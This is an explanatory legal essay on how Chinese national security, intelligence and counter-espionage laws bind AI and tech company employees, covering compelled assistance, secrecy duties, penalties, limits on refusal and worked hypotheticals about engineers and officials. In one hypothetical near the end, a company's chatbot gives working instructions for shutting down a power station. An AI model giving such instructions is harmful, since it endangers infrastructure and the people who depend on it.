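# Chinese national security law and tech employees: duties to assist the state and keep secrets

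## How Chinese security law reaches a company employee

China's national security laws put duties on private citizens and companies as well as on officials. The two kinds that matter most to people who work in technology are compelled assistance, which is a legal duty to help a state agency when it asks, and secrecy duties, which forbid a person to pass on certain information, whether it came from helping the state or from ordinary work. The National Security Law of 2015 sets the general framework, and most of the detail is in four other statutes: the National Intelligence Law of 2017, the Counter-Espionage Law as revised in 2023, the Data Security Law of 2021 and the State Secrets Law as revised in 2024.

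China's security laws apply to AI companies and their staff, although legislators did not write them specifically for such companies. The security services now treat AI as part of their business. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes warnings from the Ministry of State Security that AI can serve espionage and weapons-making, and that cheap machine-written persuasion could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. An engineer at a Chinese AI company therefore has reason to ask whether they can refuse work for the security services or the military, and whether they can tell anyone about a safety problem. The answers depend on which agency is asking, under which legal rule, and what it can do to someone who declines.

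### The agencies and who directs them

The Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus, together known as the state security organs, handle counter-espionage and civilian intelligence. The ministry belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, but its policy comes from the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The original Counter-Espionage Law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2014), put the state security organs in charge of work against spying and required the police, the secrecy administration and the military to cooperate with them. (The NPC is the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Its Standing Committee passes most statutes between the yearly full sessions.)

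The police answer to the Ministry of Public Security, also under the State Council. They deal with ordinary crime, but they also have intelligence units and inspect company networks. ChinaTechNews' *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) describes the ministry's Decree No. 176, in force since 1 October 2026, which extends those inspections beyond internet services to corporate data processing and transfers of data abroad. Companies that move data across the border face checks on how they classify it, on "algorithm safety" and on their logs of foreign users.

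Military intelligence answers separately to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi also chairs. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, this split is the most consistent feature of the system, in that the Party's security commission can set general policy and coordinate, but nobody outside the military commission directs military intelligence. How the two commissions work together in practice is not public. The National Intelligence Law refers to the state security organs and the intelligence bodies of the police and the military collectively as "national intelligence work institutions".

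The secrecy administration supervises the classification of state secrets and inspects how organisations guard them. A central Party body for secrecy work directs it.

Most companies deal far more often with their industry regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or the central bank. These regulators answer to the State Council, and the Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Party commission. In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the central bank and four other agencies jointly issued rules on classifying and protecting the data of financial information services. According to The News International's *China issues new financial data rules in major cybersecurity push* (2026), the rules apply to every such provider working in China but do not cover state secrets or military information. Although these regulators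 are not intelligence agencies, Article 52 of the National Security Law requires every state department to report promptly any security information it obtains in its work, so what a company gives its regulator may be passed on.

### Comprehensive national security

The breadth of these powers comes from the doctrine of "comprehensive national security", which Xi introduced in 2014. The main statute before then, the 1993 security law, was narrow. An introduction to the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015) describes it as mainly a law about the state security organs, especially their counter-espionage work. The Counter-Espionage Law replaced it in November 2014. A month later Li Shishi, the legislature's chief legal drafter, presented a much broader bill. Li argued in *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明* (2015) that foreseeable and unforeseeable risks had multiplied, that national security now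 covered more ground than at any time in history, and that China needed one statute to guide security work in every field.

The result was the NPC Standing Committee's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which the political regime, sovereignty, unity, territory, public welfare, sustained economic and social development "and other major State interests" are free from danger and threat, together with the capacity to keep them so. The quoted phrase leaves the list open, and Article 34 provides for the state to keep developing its security tasks as the country's needs change. Article 3 makes the people's security the purpose of this work and political security its foundation. In practice, political security means above all the Party's continued rule. Xi told the Central National Security Commission in April 2018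 that the Party's leadership of security work must be "absolute". A university reprinted the speech for its staff in the 成人继续教育学院's *教职工政治学习资料汇编* (2020).

The concept of national security includes technology. Article 24 covers home-grown, controllable technology and the protection of scientific secrets, Article 25 covers the security of core network technologies and important data, and Article 59 covers security reviews of key technologies and network products. On this reading, a training dataset or a flaw in widely used software can become a national security matter even if no spy or soldier is involved.

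Article 77 requires every citizen and organisation to report leads on activities that harm national security, truthfully provide evidence they know of, keep the state secrets they know, and give "necessary support and assistance" to the state security organs, the police and the relevant military bodies. (English translations often call the state security organs "national security bodies", because Chinese uses one term for both "state" and "national" security.) Articles 78 and 79 require companies to educate their staff about security, mobilise them against harmful acts, and cooperate when government departments take security measures. So an official's demand may well reach an engineer as a task from a manager, and the engineer may never meet the official.

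These duties are sweeping, but the law itself sets no fines or prison terms for breaching them. Article 13 provides only that people who fail in their security duties will face liability "according to the law", and other statutes define that liability. The law also contains no right to refuse. The nearest thing to a limit is the word "necessary" in Article 77, and no article specifies who decides what is necessary. Article 43 does forbid officials to exceed their powers or infringe people's lawful rights. During a state of emergency, war or defence mobilisation, Article 65 allows the authorities to impose further duties under other laws.

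People who help the state can ask for protection if doing so puts them or their close relatives in danger, and for compensation if they lose property as a result. Article 82 also gives citizens a right to criticise security work and to file complaints about officials who break the law, but only to state bodies, not to journalists, foreign colleagues or the public.

### Statutes, regulations and ministry rules

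The source of a duty matters because lower-ranking documents have less legal authority. The National People's Congress (NPC)'s *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order. Statutes, which the NPC or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council makes and the premier signs, rank below statutes. Departmental rules, which ministries make, rank below administrative regulations. A regulation may not contradict a statute, and a ministry rule may not contradict either.

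This ordering gives individuals some protection. Only a statute can create a crime or a penalty that takes away personal freedom, and the legislature cannot delegate that power to the State Council. A ministry cannot add to people's obligations or its own powers without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. This second safeguard is probably weaker than it looks in security matters, because the duties in Articles 77 and 79 are so general that they could serve as a basis for many new obligations and powers.

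Ministry rules build on higher-ranking laws and regulations. The State Council issued regulations on supply chain security in April 2026, and in June the Ministry of Commerce followed with 22 articles of rules on the scope and procedure of investigations, as reported in Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026). Decree No. 176, a police ministry rule, similarly draws on the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a State Council regulation on network data.

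Recent lawmaking has carried security language well beyond intelligence work. Under the Foreign Trade Law as revised in December 2025, the authorities may restrict trade linked to activities that endanger China's "sovereignty, security or development interests", according to Caixin's *China Revises Foreign Trade Law to Include National Security* (2025). A 2026 State Council regulation added security reviews and data controls to investment abroad, as China Briefing's *China's New ODI Regulation* (2026) describes. And the amended Cybersecurity Law now includes an article on Party leadership and the comprehensive security concept, which Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* quotes. The main dates are these:

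| Date | Law or rule | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2014 | Counter-Espionage Law replaces the 1993 security law | Statute |
| July 2015 | National Security Law | Statute |
| June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law (passed in 2016) and National Intelligence Law take effect | Statutes |
| September 2021 | Data Security Law takes effect | Statute |
| July 2023 | Revised Counter-Espionage Law takes effect | Statute |
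| May 2024 | Revised State Secrets Law takes effect | Statute |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law and revised law on public security penalties take effect | Statutes |
| March 2026 | Revised Foreign Trade Law takes effect | Statute |
| April 2026 | Regulations on industrial and supply chain security | State Council regulation |
| June 2026 | Rules on supply chain security investigations | Ministry rule |
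| October 2026 | Decree No. 176 on police inspection of networks and data takes effect | Ministry rule |

### From a warning at work to prison

Employer discipline is the mildest consequence and needs no decision by the state. A company can warn an employee, take away a project or a bonus, or dismiss them under its own rules and the employment contract. An employee who disputes the discipline goes to labour arbitration and then to a civil court. When a security demand comes through a manager, a reluctant employee is likely to face discipline first.

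Government agencies impose administrative penalties without a criminal trial. The NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (2021) lists warnings, public criticism, fines, confiscation, loss of licences, bans on working in a field, closure of a business and administrative detention. Administrative detention normally lasts at most 15 days for a single offence. Only a statute can create it, and only the police and other bodies that a statute names can impose it. A State Council regulation can create any of the other penalties. A ministry rule can fill in the details of penalties that already exist in higher law. If no higher law covers the matter, a ministry rule can create only minor penalties, such as warnings and capped fines. A notice or circular below the rank of a ministry rule cannot create a penalty.

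Criminal punishment requires a conviction in court. An agency that suspects a crime must pass the case to the criminal authorities and cannot settle it with a fine. If the person has already spent days in administrative detention for the same act, the court deducts them from the sentence. The police follow one Ministry of Public Security rulebook for administrative cases, *公安机关办理行政案件程序规定* (2020), and another for criminal cases, *公安机关办理刑事案件程序规定* (2020). The criminal rulebook covers summons, bail, detention, arrest and "residential surveillance", which confines a suspect to a home or another designated place for up to six months. All of these can happen before a verdict, so a suspect who is never convicted can still be confined for far longer than administrative detention allows.

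### Why courts offer little check

On paper, a person can challenge an administrative penalty. They can ask for reconsideration, a review inside the administration, under a law whose latest revision took effect in January 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Reconsideration Law of the People's Republic of China*. They can also sue under the NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which allows court challenges to fines and administrative detention and requires the agency to prove that its decision was lawful. The Supreme People's Court encourages such suits in everyday matters. In October 2025 it publicised seven cases, including a driver's challenge to a traffic penalty at a junction without a proper "No Right Turn" sign, according to China Daily's *Law reinforces supervision of administrative acts* (2025).

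Much of this does not apply in security cases. Article 13 of the Administrative Procedure Law bars suits over acts of state in defence and diplomacy, direct challenges to regulations and ministry rules, and suits over decisions that a statute makes final. The Supreme People's Court's *关于适用《中华人民共和国行政诉讼法》的解释* (2018) limits the exclusion for acts of state to defence and foreign affairs acts that bodies such as the State Council or the Central Military Commission carry out in the name of the state, and to steps such as declaring an emergency. A fine from a local state security bureau does not obviously fall within this exclusion.

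Article 1 of the same interpretation leaves a bigger gap, because it bars administrative suits over anything the police or state security organs do under the express authority of the Criminal Procedure Law. Once they open a criminal case, a suspect can contest a search or an arrest only within the criminal process. The article also bars suits over "administrative guidance", or non-binding official advice. If officials only advise an engineer not to travel or publish, the engineer would have trouble finding a decision to challenge.

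Access to evidence is another obstacle. The parties to a suit may read the court file except for material that involves state secrets, and a lawyer who sees such material must keep it confidential. A plaintiff may therefore never learn the reasons for the decision against them.

The courts also lack final authority to interpret statutes, which belongs to the NPC Standing Committee. A judge can apply a phrase like "necessary support" in one case but cannot settle its meaning for all cases. A citizen or company that thinks a State Council regulation violates a statute can only recommend that the Standing Committee's staff review it. Article 41 of the National Security Law makes the courts responsible for punishing crimes against national security, but the law does not give them the job of supervising the security agencies. A judge who ruled against a state security bureau would also be ruling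 on a subject that Article 4 places under Party leadership, and some foreign analysts conclude that Party power matters more here than any statute.

### Five questions for every case

The agencies, ranks and penalties combine differently in each dispute. The same five questions help to sort them out:

1. Whom does the rule bind? Some duties fall on every citizen, others only on companies that handle certain data or on people whose posts give them access to state secrets.
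2. What triggers the duty? It may be a request from an agency, an event such as the discovery of a software flaw, or simply holding a particular job.
3. What can the authority demand or forbid? Handing over a document is a much smaller thing than months of technical work, and a ban on publishing differs from a ban on leaving the country.
4. What is the penalty, and who imposes it? A statute may punish people who actively obstruct officials and leave open what happens to someone who only declines to help.
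5. Where can the person object? Depending on the decision, the answer may be the employer, labour arbitration, a higher agency, a court, or nowhere at all.

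## The National Intelligence Law: the duty to support intelligence work

The National Intelligence Law was China's first public statute on intelligence work. The NPC Standing Committee passed it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. It has only 32 articles, and foreign readers know it mostly for Article 7, which obliges organisations and citizens to help the intelligence agencies. An amendment in April 2018 did not change that duty. The only visible difference from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is in Article 24, which added veterans' affairs and medical insurance to the departments that help to resettle people who have contributed to intelligence work. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated its translation in March 2026 and still gives the 2018 version, so that version is very probably in force.

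### The duty to help and the power to require help

Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work according to law, and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. The state promises to protect those who help. The article does not specify any tasks.

Article 14 allows the national intelligence work institutions, when lawfully carrying out intelligence work, to require "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation from the state bodies, organisations and citizens concerned. The Chinese verb, 要求, can mean either to request or to demand. The Government of Canada translates it as "request", while Tanner (2017), an American specialist on Chinese policing, uses "demand" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Because Article 7 makes supporting intelligence work a duty, the Article 14 power is clearly more than a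 power to make polite requests.

The power's reach depends on what counts as intelligence work, which the law does not define. Tanner contrasts this with Executive Order 12333, the main US presidential order on intelligence, which has detailed definitions, limits and prohibitions. Article 2 of the Chinese law gives only the purposes of intelligence work, which are to inform major state decisions and help prevent risks to national security. The interests at stake are much the same open-ended list as in the National Security Law. Studies of foreign chip supplies or a rival country's AI models would fit this description.

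Article 12 also lets the agencies "establish cooperative relationships" with individuals and organisations and entrust work to them, following state rules that the article does not name. A 2024 Chinese journal article, *国家安全视阈下情报公私合作模式研究*, treats such provisions as a structural basis for public-private cooperation in intelligence, and recommends more detailed design and tighter control of implementation risks. Words like "cooperative" and "entrust" normally imply that the other side has agreed. Article 12 would also have little purpose if Article 14 already allowed an agency to order any amount of work from anyone. A lawyer could therefore argue that Article 14 covers help with a particular task and that longer assignments need an agreement under Article 12. The law does not draw that line expressly, and an agency could answer that months of work were "necessary".

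### Access to files and property

Article 16 allows intelligence officers on a lawful task to enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and read or take relevant files, materials and items. They must follow state rules, obtain approval and show their credentials. The article does not name the approving body or require officers to show the approval to the person they are questioning.

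Under Article 17, officers may take priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, or requisition them according to law. Where necessary, they may also install their own workplaces and equipment. Afterwards they must return or restore what they used, pay the prescribed costs and compensate for any loss. A company office or telephone system plainly falls within this list, but an employee's labour does not, and it is at least doubtful whether a trained AI model does.

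Article 15 allows intelligence agencies to use "technical reconnaissance measures", which generally means covert technical surveillance, after strict approval procedures that the law does not specify. The agencies therefore do not always need a company's help to obtain communications, and an engineer may first see the material after someone else has intercepted it.

### Limits on the agencies

Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids the agencies and their staff from exceeding or abusing their powers and from leaking state secrets, trade secrets or personal information. Staff who do so face discipline or prosecution under Article 31. The law therefore forbids staff from leaking customer data that a company hands over, but no article restricts how the agencies may use it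 for intelligence.

Anyone may report officers who break the law or abuse their powers. Under Article 27, the body that accepts the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result. Nobody may retaliate, and the agencies must keep the complainant's identity confidential. These protections only help people who know where to complain and about what. Amnesty International's *Submission to the NPC Standing Committee’s Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017), written about the draft, objected that the public had too little information about each agency's powers to use the complaint right properly, and that no independent court had to approve intrusions on privacy. The final text fixed neither problem.

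Tanner adds that the law contains no procedure for suspending an improper demand while someone contests it, and that companies may have to complain to the agencies that made the demand. Their Chinese lawyers may hesitate to help, because 2016 rules on the legal profession punish statements or actions that the authorities consider a threat to national security. Article 27 therefore mostly offers a remedy after the fact. It also covers only misconduct by officials, so an engineer who thinks a lawful intelligence project is technically unsafe cannot use it to report that concern.

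### Penalties for obstruction and leaks

Article 28 applies to people who break the law by obstructing the agencies or their staff in lawful intelligence work. The intelligence agency may recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or a state security organ or the police may issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. If the obstruction is a crime, the authorities can prosecute.

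The Chinese word for the employer's action, 处分, covers disciplinary measures in general, although one machine translation of the 2017 text renders it as "dismissing" the person. Under the article, military intelligence can recommend discipline, but only the state security organs and the police can warn or detain. There is no fine, so a company that obstructs intelligence work seems to face no more than a warning under this law unless it commits a crime. The Data Security Law does have fines for refusing to provide data.

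The word "lawful" should also matter, because on its face Article 28 does not prohibit resisting an unlawful demand. But the officers making the demand will presumably think it lawful, and the person facing them must decide on the spot whether to risk detention by resisting.

Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Its wording is narrower than Article 7's, which covers "national intelligence work secrets" without requiring that they be state secrets. An employee who reveals an unclassified request from an intelligence officer might therefore breach Article 7 but not Article 29. That would be a weak defence, since the employee may not know whether the matter is classified, and other secrecy laws may apply. Article 7 sets no end date, so the duty of secrecy presumably continues after the task ends and after the employee leaves the company.

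The Ministry of State Security uses the law as a basis for enforcement. According to CISTEC, a Japanese export-control organisation, the ministry cited it in April 2024 as one of the bases for new procedural rules on administrative and criminal cases. Those rules include provisions for inspecting phones and computers.

### What changed between the draft and the final law

The NPC published a draft on 16 May 2017 and took comments until 4 June. The law passed six weeks after the draft appeared, leaving little time to debate its wording.

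Article 6 of the draft law required state organs, armed forces, political parties, social groups, enterprises, public institutions, organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Draft Intelligence Law Portends Further Squeeze on China’s Civil Society* (2017). Draft Article 13 went further and obliged government departments, enterprises, other organisations and citizens to collect intelligence and collaborate. Article 7 of the final law refers only to "any organisation or citizen".

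Tanner reads the shorter wording as a partial retreat: the drafters had to soften the demands and be less explicit about whom they covered. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, Carlsson (2025) instead thinks the legislature deliberately chose a general word to cover every kind of organisation. Carlsson's reading is more convincing, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense and "any" leaves no room for an exemption. Tanner also doubted that the change would help foreign businesses much in practice, because officers could still approach staff as individuals.

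Much of the rest of the draft survived in the final law. Jones Day's *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is On Its Way* (2017) describes powers in the draft to inspect files, enter restricted areas and commandeer vehicles and buildings, all of which reappear in Articles 16 and 17. The draft already provided for up to 15 days' detention for obstruction or leaks. Chinese Human Rights Defenders described this as a penalty for citizens who did not collaborate, while Jones Day described it as a penalty for obstruction. Commentators have disagreed in the same way about the final text.

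### Defensive or offensive work

Tanner's main argument is that the law moved citizens' duties from defence to offence. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 obliged people to prevent and stop spying against China, whereas the National Intelligence Law obliges them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence.

Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, disputed this in the Financial Times. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* quotes Gu as accepting that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work, but saying that this work "must be defensive in nature" and that the article does not authorise "pre-emptive spying". Zhou Hanhua makes a fuller academic case in *國家安全法律義務的性質辨析*, published in the Chinese law journal 中外法学. Zhou reads the constitution and the security laws together and concludes that citizens and organisations have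 a duty to protect national security when something threatens it. Zhou argues that Australian laws, by contrast, impose both defensive and offensive duties to assist intelligence, and that Australian critics have projected features of their own system onto China's.

Article 11 gives Gu and Zhou some support. It requires the agencies to collect intelligence on harmful acts that foreign bodies commit, direct or fund, or that domestic and foreign actors commit together, so that the state can prevent, stop and punish them. Read alone, this describes counter-intelligence. But Article 11 lists what the agencies must do and does not limit them to those tasks. Article 2 also has them inform major state decisions, whether or not a threat exists, and Article 10 allows them to work abroad by whatever "necessary" means the law permits. A ministry that wanted to know another country's negotiating position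 could describe the work as informing a decision.

The defensive limit is therefore Chinese scholars' interpretation, and no article of the law contains it. Tanner's reading fits the words better. But Article 7 creates a duty to support intelligence work "according to law", and Article 14 implies that an agency would ask for something first, so it would go too far to conclude that the law orders citizens to spy on their own initiative. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. This overstates the duty, although "support" could include help with stealing secrets if an agency asked for it.

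The distinction matters less to a person who objects to all intelligence work. The Diplomat points out that Chinese citizens are still obliged to take part under Gu's account.

### Is refusal obstruction?

Tanner notes that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate. No article expressly allows a person to refuse. But in 2024 Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, doubted that Article 7 requires active participation in intelligence work, and he found no penalty for simple non-cooperation.

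Daum is right about the penalty, at least on the face of the text. Article 28 punishes people who "obstruct" (阻碍) and does not mention refusing or failing to help. Chinese drafters can punish refusal explicitly when they intend to, as they did in Article 21 of the State Council's 2017 implementing rules for the Counter-Espionage Law. That article applies to a person who knows of someone else's spying and refuses to give evidence when the state security organs ask for it.

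Article 22 of those rules, which covers people who refuse a legal duty to assist counter-espionage work, is harder to interpret. In The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, Hoffman and Kania translate it so that the refusal itself "constitutes an intention to obstruct", which makes every refusal punishable. The Chinese can also mean that a refusal is punishable only where it constitutes intentional obstruction. This second translation seems more natural, because Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law uses the same construction (构成……的) for prosecution "if it constitutes a crime", and nobody reads that as making all obstruction criminal. Still, an official could defend either translation.

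The rules also implement a different statute, which the legislature has since revised. Their Article 25 extends them to work against other acts that endanger national security, but does not clearly extend them to collecting foreign intelligence. The rules show that Chinese regulators have linked refusal with obstruction in a related field, but they do not settle what Article 28 means.

Daum's doubt about active participation is less convincing. Article 25 of the National Intelligence Law provides benefits for people who suffer disability or death because they carried out intelligence work or "supported, assisted and cooperated with" it, the same verbs that Article 7 uses. The drafters evidently had in mind help that could get someone killed, not just letting an officer read a file. This makes it hard to limit the verbs to passive tolerance, though it does not prove that anyone can be made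 to do such dangerous work, since the benefits may be meant mainly for willing helpers.

There appears to be no published case in which the authorities punished a person under Article 28 for refusing to help. This is only weak evidence that refusal is safe, because such cases may go unpublicized and the people involved may have a duty to keep them secret. The lack of published cases also doesn't support confident claims that the authorities routinely jail people for refusing.

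Carlsson doubts that the law's wording makes much difference to Chinese citizens, arguing that their duty to help the intelligence services is older than the law and comes from custom and the Party's power. In this view, the law confirms existing practice. The Government of Canada similarly lists compelled cooperation and commandeered transport and lodging among practices observers had long seen. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* makes the strongest claim, calling refusal "all but impossible" whatever the law provides.

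The 2015 National Security Law lends this view some support, since it already required "necessary support and assistance" for the state security organs. The 2017 law added a duty specific to intelligence work and a penalty for obstructing it. Neither the text nor the published record can show how often people refuse quietly and suffer no consequences. Carlsson's argument is a good reason not to treat the gap in Article 28 as a right to refuse, but it is weaker as a prediction of what will happen to a particular employee, who may have a cautious employer or a replaceable skill, or may deal with an official who would rather find a volunteer.

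### Citizens abroad, foreign staff and subsidiaries

Article 7 applies to "citizens" and contains no territorial limit. Carlsson concludes that it also applies to Chinese citizens who live abroad. China does not recognise dual nationality, so its authorities still regard a person who takes another passport without giving up Chinese citizenship as a Chinese citizen. Even people who formally renounce Chinese citizenship may later be treated as citizens. The Chinese authorities insist that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has taken back Chinese citizenship.

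The law contains no clause on how to enforce the duty overseas. Chinese officers have no lawful power to detain a researcher in Stockholm for 15 days. They are more likely to apply pressure through the researcher's relatives or property in China, and Carlsson points out that this also works on people who are not Chinese citizens.

Articles 7 and 14 impose duties on individuals only if they are Chinese citizens, but Tanner observes that the powers to question people and requisition property refer to "individuals" generally. A foreign engineer in Shanghai may therefore have no duty to support Chinese intelligence, unlike Chinese colleagues in the same office, but still have to deal with officers who want to see files. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned American companies that China's security laws may compel their local Chinese staff to assist intelligence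 efforts.

According to Carlsson, a foreign company's Chinese branch or subsidiary has to comply, but its parent abroad does not. If the parent is Chinese, Carlsson argues, the duty may extend to its subsidiaries in other countries, because nothing in the law prevents it from covering a whole corporate group. This is an inference, since the law never mentions subsidiaries. The state has a more certain way to involve these subsidiaries through their parent, which is itself an organisation under Article 7 and can give them instructions or put Chinese citizens in charge of them.

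Chinese officials have said that companies should follow local law when it forbids what the parent company has asked for. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* reports that Zhang Yesui, then the spokesman for China's legislature, said organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work but that China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Huawei commissioned legal opinions to make a similar case. Zhang's statement is useful as a declaration of policy, but it does not appear in the law, and a company could not easily enforce it against an intelligence agency at home.

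### An example: user logs, then a model

Tanner recounts that shortly before the law passed, a corporate cybersecurity specialist told a teleconference that officers might arrive at a company's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation. Suppose that two officers from the local state security bureau visit an engineer at a Chinese company that runs a chatbot. The engineer maintains the model, and the officers want the conversation logs of several users they suspect of working with a foreign intelligence service.

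The law clearly covers this request. The logs are "materials" under Article 16, and handing them over is an obvious form of assistance under Article 14. The stated purpose also falls within Article 11, so the request would be covered even under Gu's defensive reading. The engineer can ask to see the officers' credentials and can reasonably ask whether they have the approval Article 16 requires. The engineer can also refer the officers to the legal department, since the logs belong to the company and an individual employee may have no authority to release them. It would be hard to call that referral obstruction, but deleting the logs or lying about where they are would be obstruction on almost any reading.

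A flat refusal falls within the gap that Tanner identified. An officer has a fairly strong argument that refusing blocks the work if the engineer is the only person who can retrieve the logs, but the refusal obstructs very little if a colleague can retrieve them in five minutes. In practice, the officers would probably go to the company, which has its own duties under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, so the engineer would gain little by refusing. The engineer also could not safely warn the users, because Article 7 requires secrecy about the request.

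A month later the officers return and want the engineer to adapt a model to sort intercepted messages by topic and urgency. This would take weeks of skilled work and make the engineer a builder of an intelligence tool. The officers would have to rely on Article 14 and argue that the work is "necessary" assistance, or use Article 12 and propose a cooperative relationship. They cannot use Article 16, because the tool does not exist yet and so there is no file to take. Article 17 allows them to requisition premises and communications equipment, but not a person's labour.

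Here the engineer has a better case for declining. A task this long looks like the entrusted work of Article 12, which suggests that it depends on agreement, and someone who openly declines to write new software has not interfered with anything the agency was already doing. An engineer who accepts and then secretly sabotages the model would more clearly be obstructing the work. But the law contains no right to decline and sets no fixed limit on what is "necessary", and the agency could treat a refusal as obstruction and leave the engineer to contest the penalty afterwards.

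The officers may never need to invoke Article 28, because they can make their agreement with the company instead. The engineer's refusal then becomes a dispute with the employer. If the agency does invoke the article, its mildest option is to recommend that the employer discipline the engineer. The article does not expressly oblige the employer to follow the recommendation, but few companies would want to refuse a state security bureau over one employee.

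Suppose the engineer takes the job and finds that the model often marks harmless messages in a minority language as urgent threats. These errors could put people under investigation. The engineer can raise the problem with the officers and with colleagues on the project. If officers knowingly abuse the results, Article 27 allows a complaint to the authorities. The law provides no channel for reporting the flaw to an outside safety researcher, and describing it publicly could reveal that the project exists and what it does.

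## The Counter-Espionage Law: investigations and a wider definition of spying

The Counter-Espionage Law is China's main statute against foreign spying. It defines espionage, gives the state security organs powers to investigate it, and requires citizens and companies to cooperate. The NPC Standing Committee passed a much longer version on 26 April 2023. Under the law, officers could question an engineer at an AI company as a witness about a colleague, or investigate the engineer as a suspect for sending something abroad.

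### What the legislature changed in 2023

Wu Yuliang, who presented the first draft in August 2022 for the legislature's committee on supervision and justice, said the 2014 law was unclear about what counted as espionage and gave officers too few administrative powers. The revision expanded the law from 40 articles to 71. Officers can now obtain data, summon people for questioning, look into suspects' property and have the border authorities stop people from leaving China. Article 36 covers online content linked to espionage and the risk of cyberattacks. It allows the authorities to make internet companies fix flaws, remove apps or suspend services. In an emergency, the state security organs can give some of these orders directly.

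The best-known change is to the definition of espionage. The 2014 law covered stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence, as Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* explains. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) adds "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", a phrase the law does not define. The legislature's report on the final draft described the old definition as rather narrow and the expansion as moderate.

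Jeremy Daum saw less of a break with the past. In The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023), he pointed out that "intelligence" was already a very broad term and said that the revision "doubled down" on the agencies' discretion. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000) supports this view by defining intelligence, for criminal cases, as matters that concern national security and interests and that are not yet public or should not become public. Almost any unpublished document in the new category would fit that definition. The new wording goes further mainly because it does not require the material to be non-public.

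The revision also did not change the Criminal Law. Article 111 of that law punishes people who supply foreigners with state secrets or intelligence, but does not mention the new category. Someone who gives an ordinary foreign recipient material that falls only in the new category therefore seems to face administrative penalties rather than prison. This offers little protection, because a court can usually find that unpublished material is intelligence.

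### Who must be on the other side

Article 4 lists six kinds of espionage, with different requirements for who else is involved:

| Conduct | Who must be involved |
| --- | --- |
| Activities that endanger China's national security | A spy organisation or its agent, or people it directs, funds or colludes with |
| Joining, taking tasks from or defecting to a spy organisation | A spy organisation or its agent |
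| Stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing secrets, intelligence or other security-related material, or turning a state official | Any other overseas organisation or individual, or people they direct, fund or collude with |
| Cyberattacks on state bodies, holders of secrets or key infrastructure | A spy organisation or its agent, or people it directs, funds or colludes with |
| Pointing out targets for attack | An enemy |
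| "Other espionage activities" | Not specified |

The rule on security-related material matters most for disclosures, because the recipient need not be a spy. The State Council's 2017 implementing rules interpret "overseas" to include the Chinese branches of foreign organisations and people without Chinese nationality who live in China, so a foreign correspondent in Beijing is an overseas individual and a foreign institute's Shanghai office is an overseas organisation.

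The Ministry of State Security decides which bodies are spy organisations and who their agents are. The implementing rules do not require it to publish these decisions, so an engineer cannot reliably check whether a recipient is a spy organisation or agent before sharing information.

A Chinese engineer who provides material falls under this rule only if an overseas party directs or funds the act, or if the engineer colludes with one. The 2017 rules define collusion as planning or carrying out espionage with a foreign party, accepting its money or instructions for espionage, or contacting it and obtaining its help for that purpose. The definition is partly circular because it assumes the activity is already espionage. Still, one unsolicited email to a stranger is harder to call collusion than a month of agreed exchanges.

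The crime in Article 111 does not separately require collusion. The Supreme People's Court interprets it to cover anyone who illegally sends state secrets or intelligence to a foreign recipient over the internet. An engineer might therefore have a good argument that an email was not espionage under Article 4 and still face a criminal charge.

### Could a safety report count as spying?

A safety report could count as spying, depending mostly on its contents. Suppose an engineer finds that a company's chatbot gives working instructions for shutting down a power station, and that managers plan to release it anyway. The engineer decides to tell a safety researcher in London.

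If the engineer describes only tests that any user could run on the public product, the case for espionage is weak, because the researcher could get the same results alone and it is hard to say what the engineer illegally provided. Sharing internal test logs is riskier, because they are unpublished and deal with attacks on infrastructure, so an official could plausibly call them intelligence. The official's case is much stronger if the electricity company itself uses the model and the logs reveal how to attack its systems.

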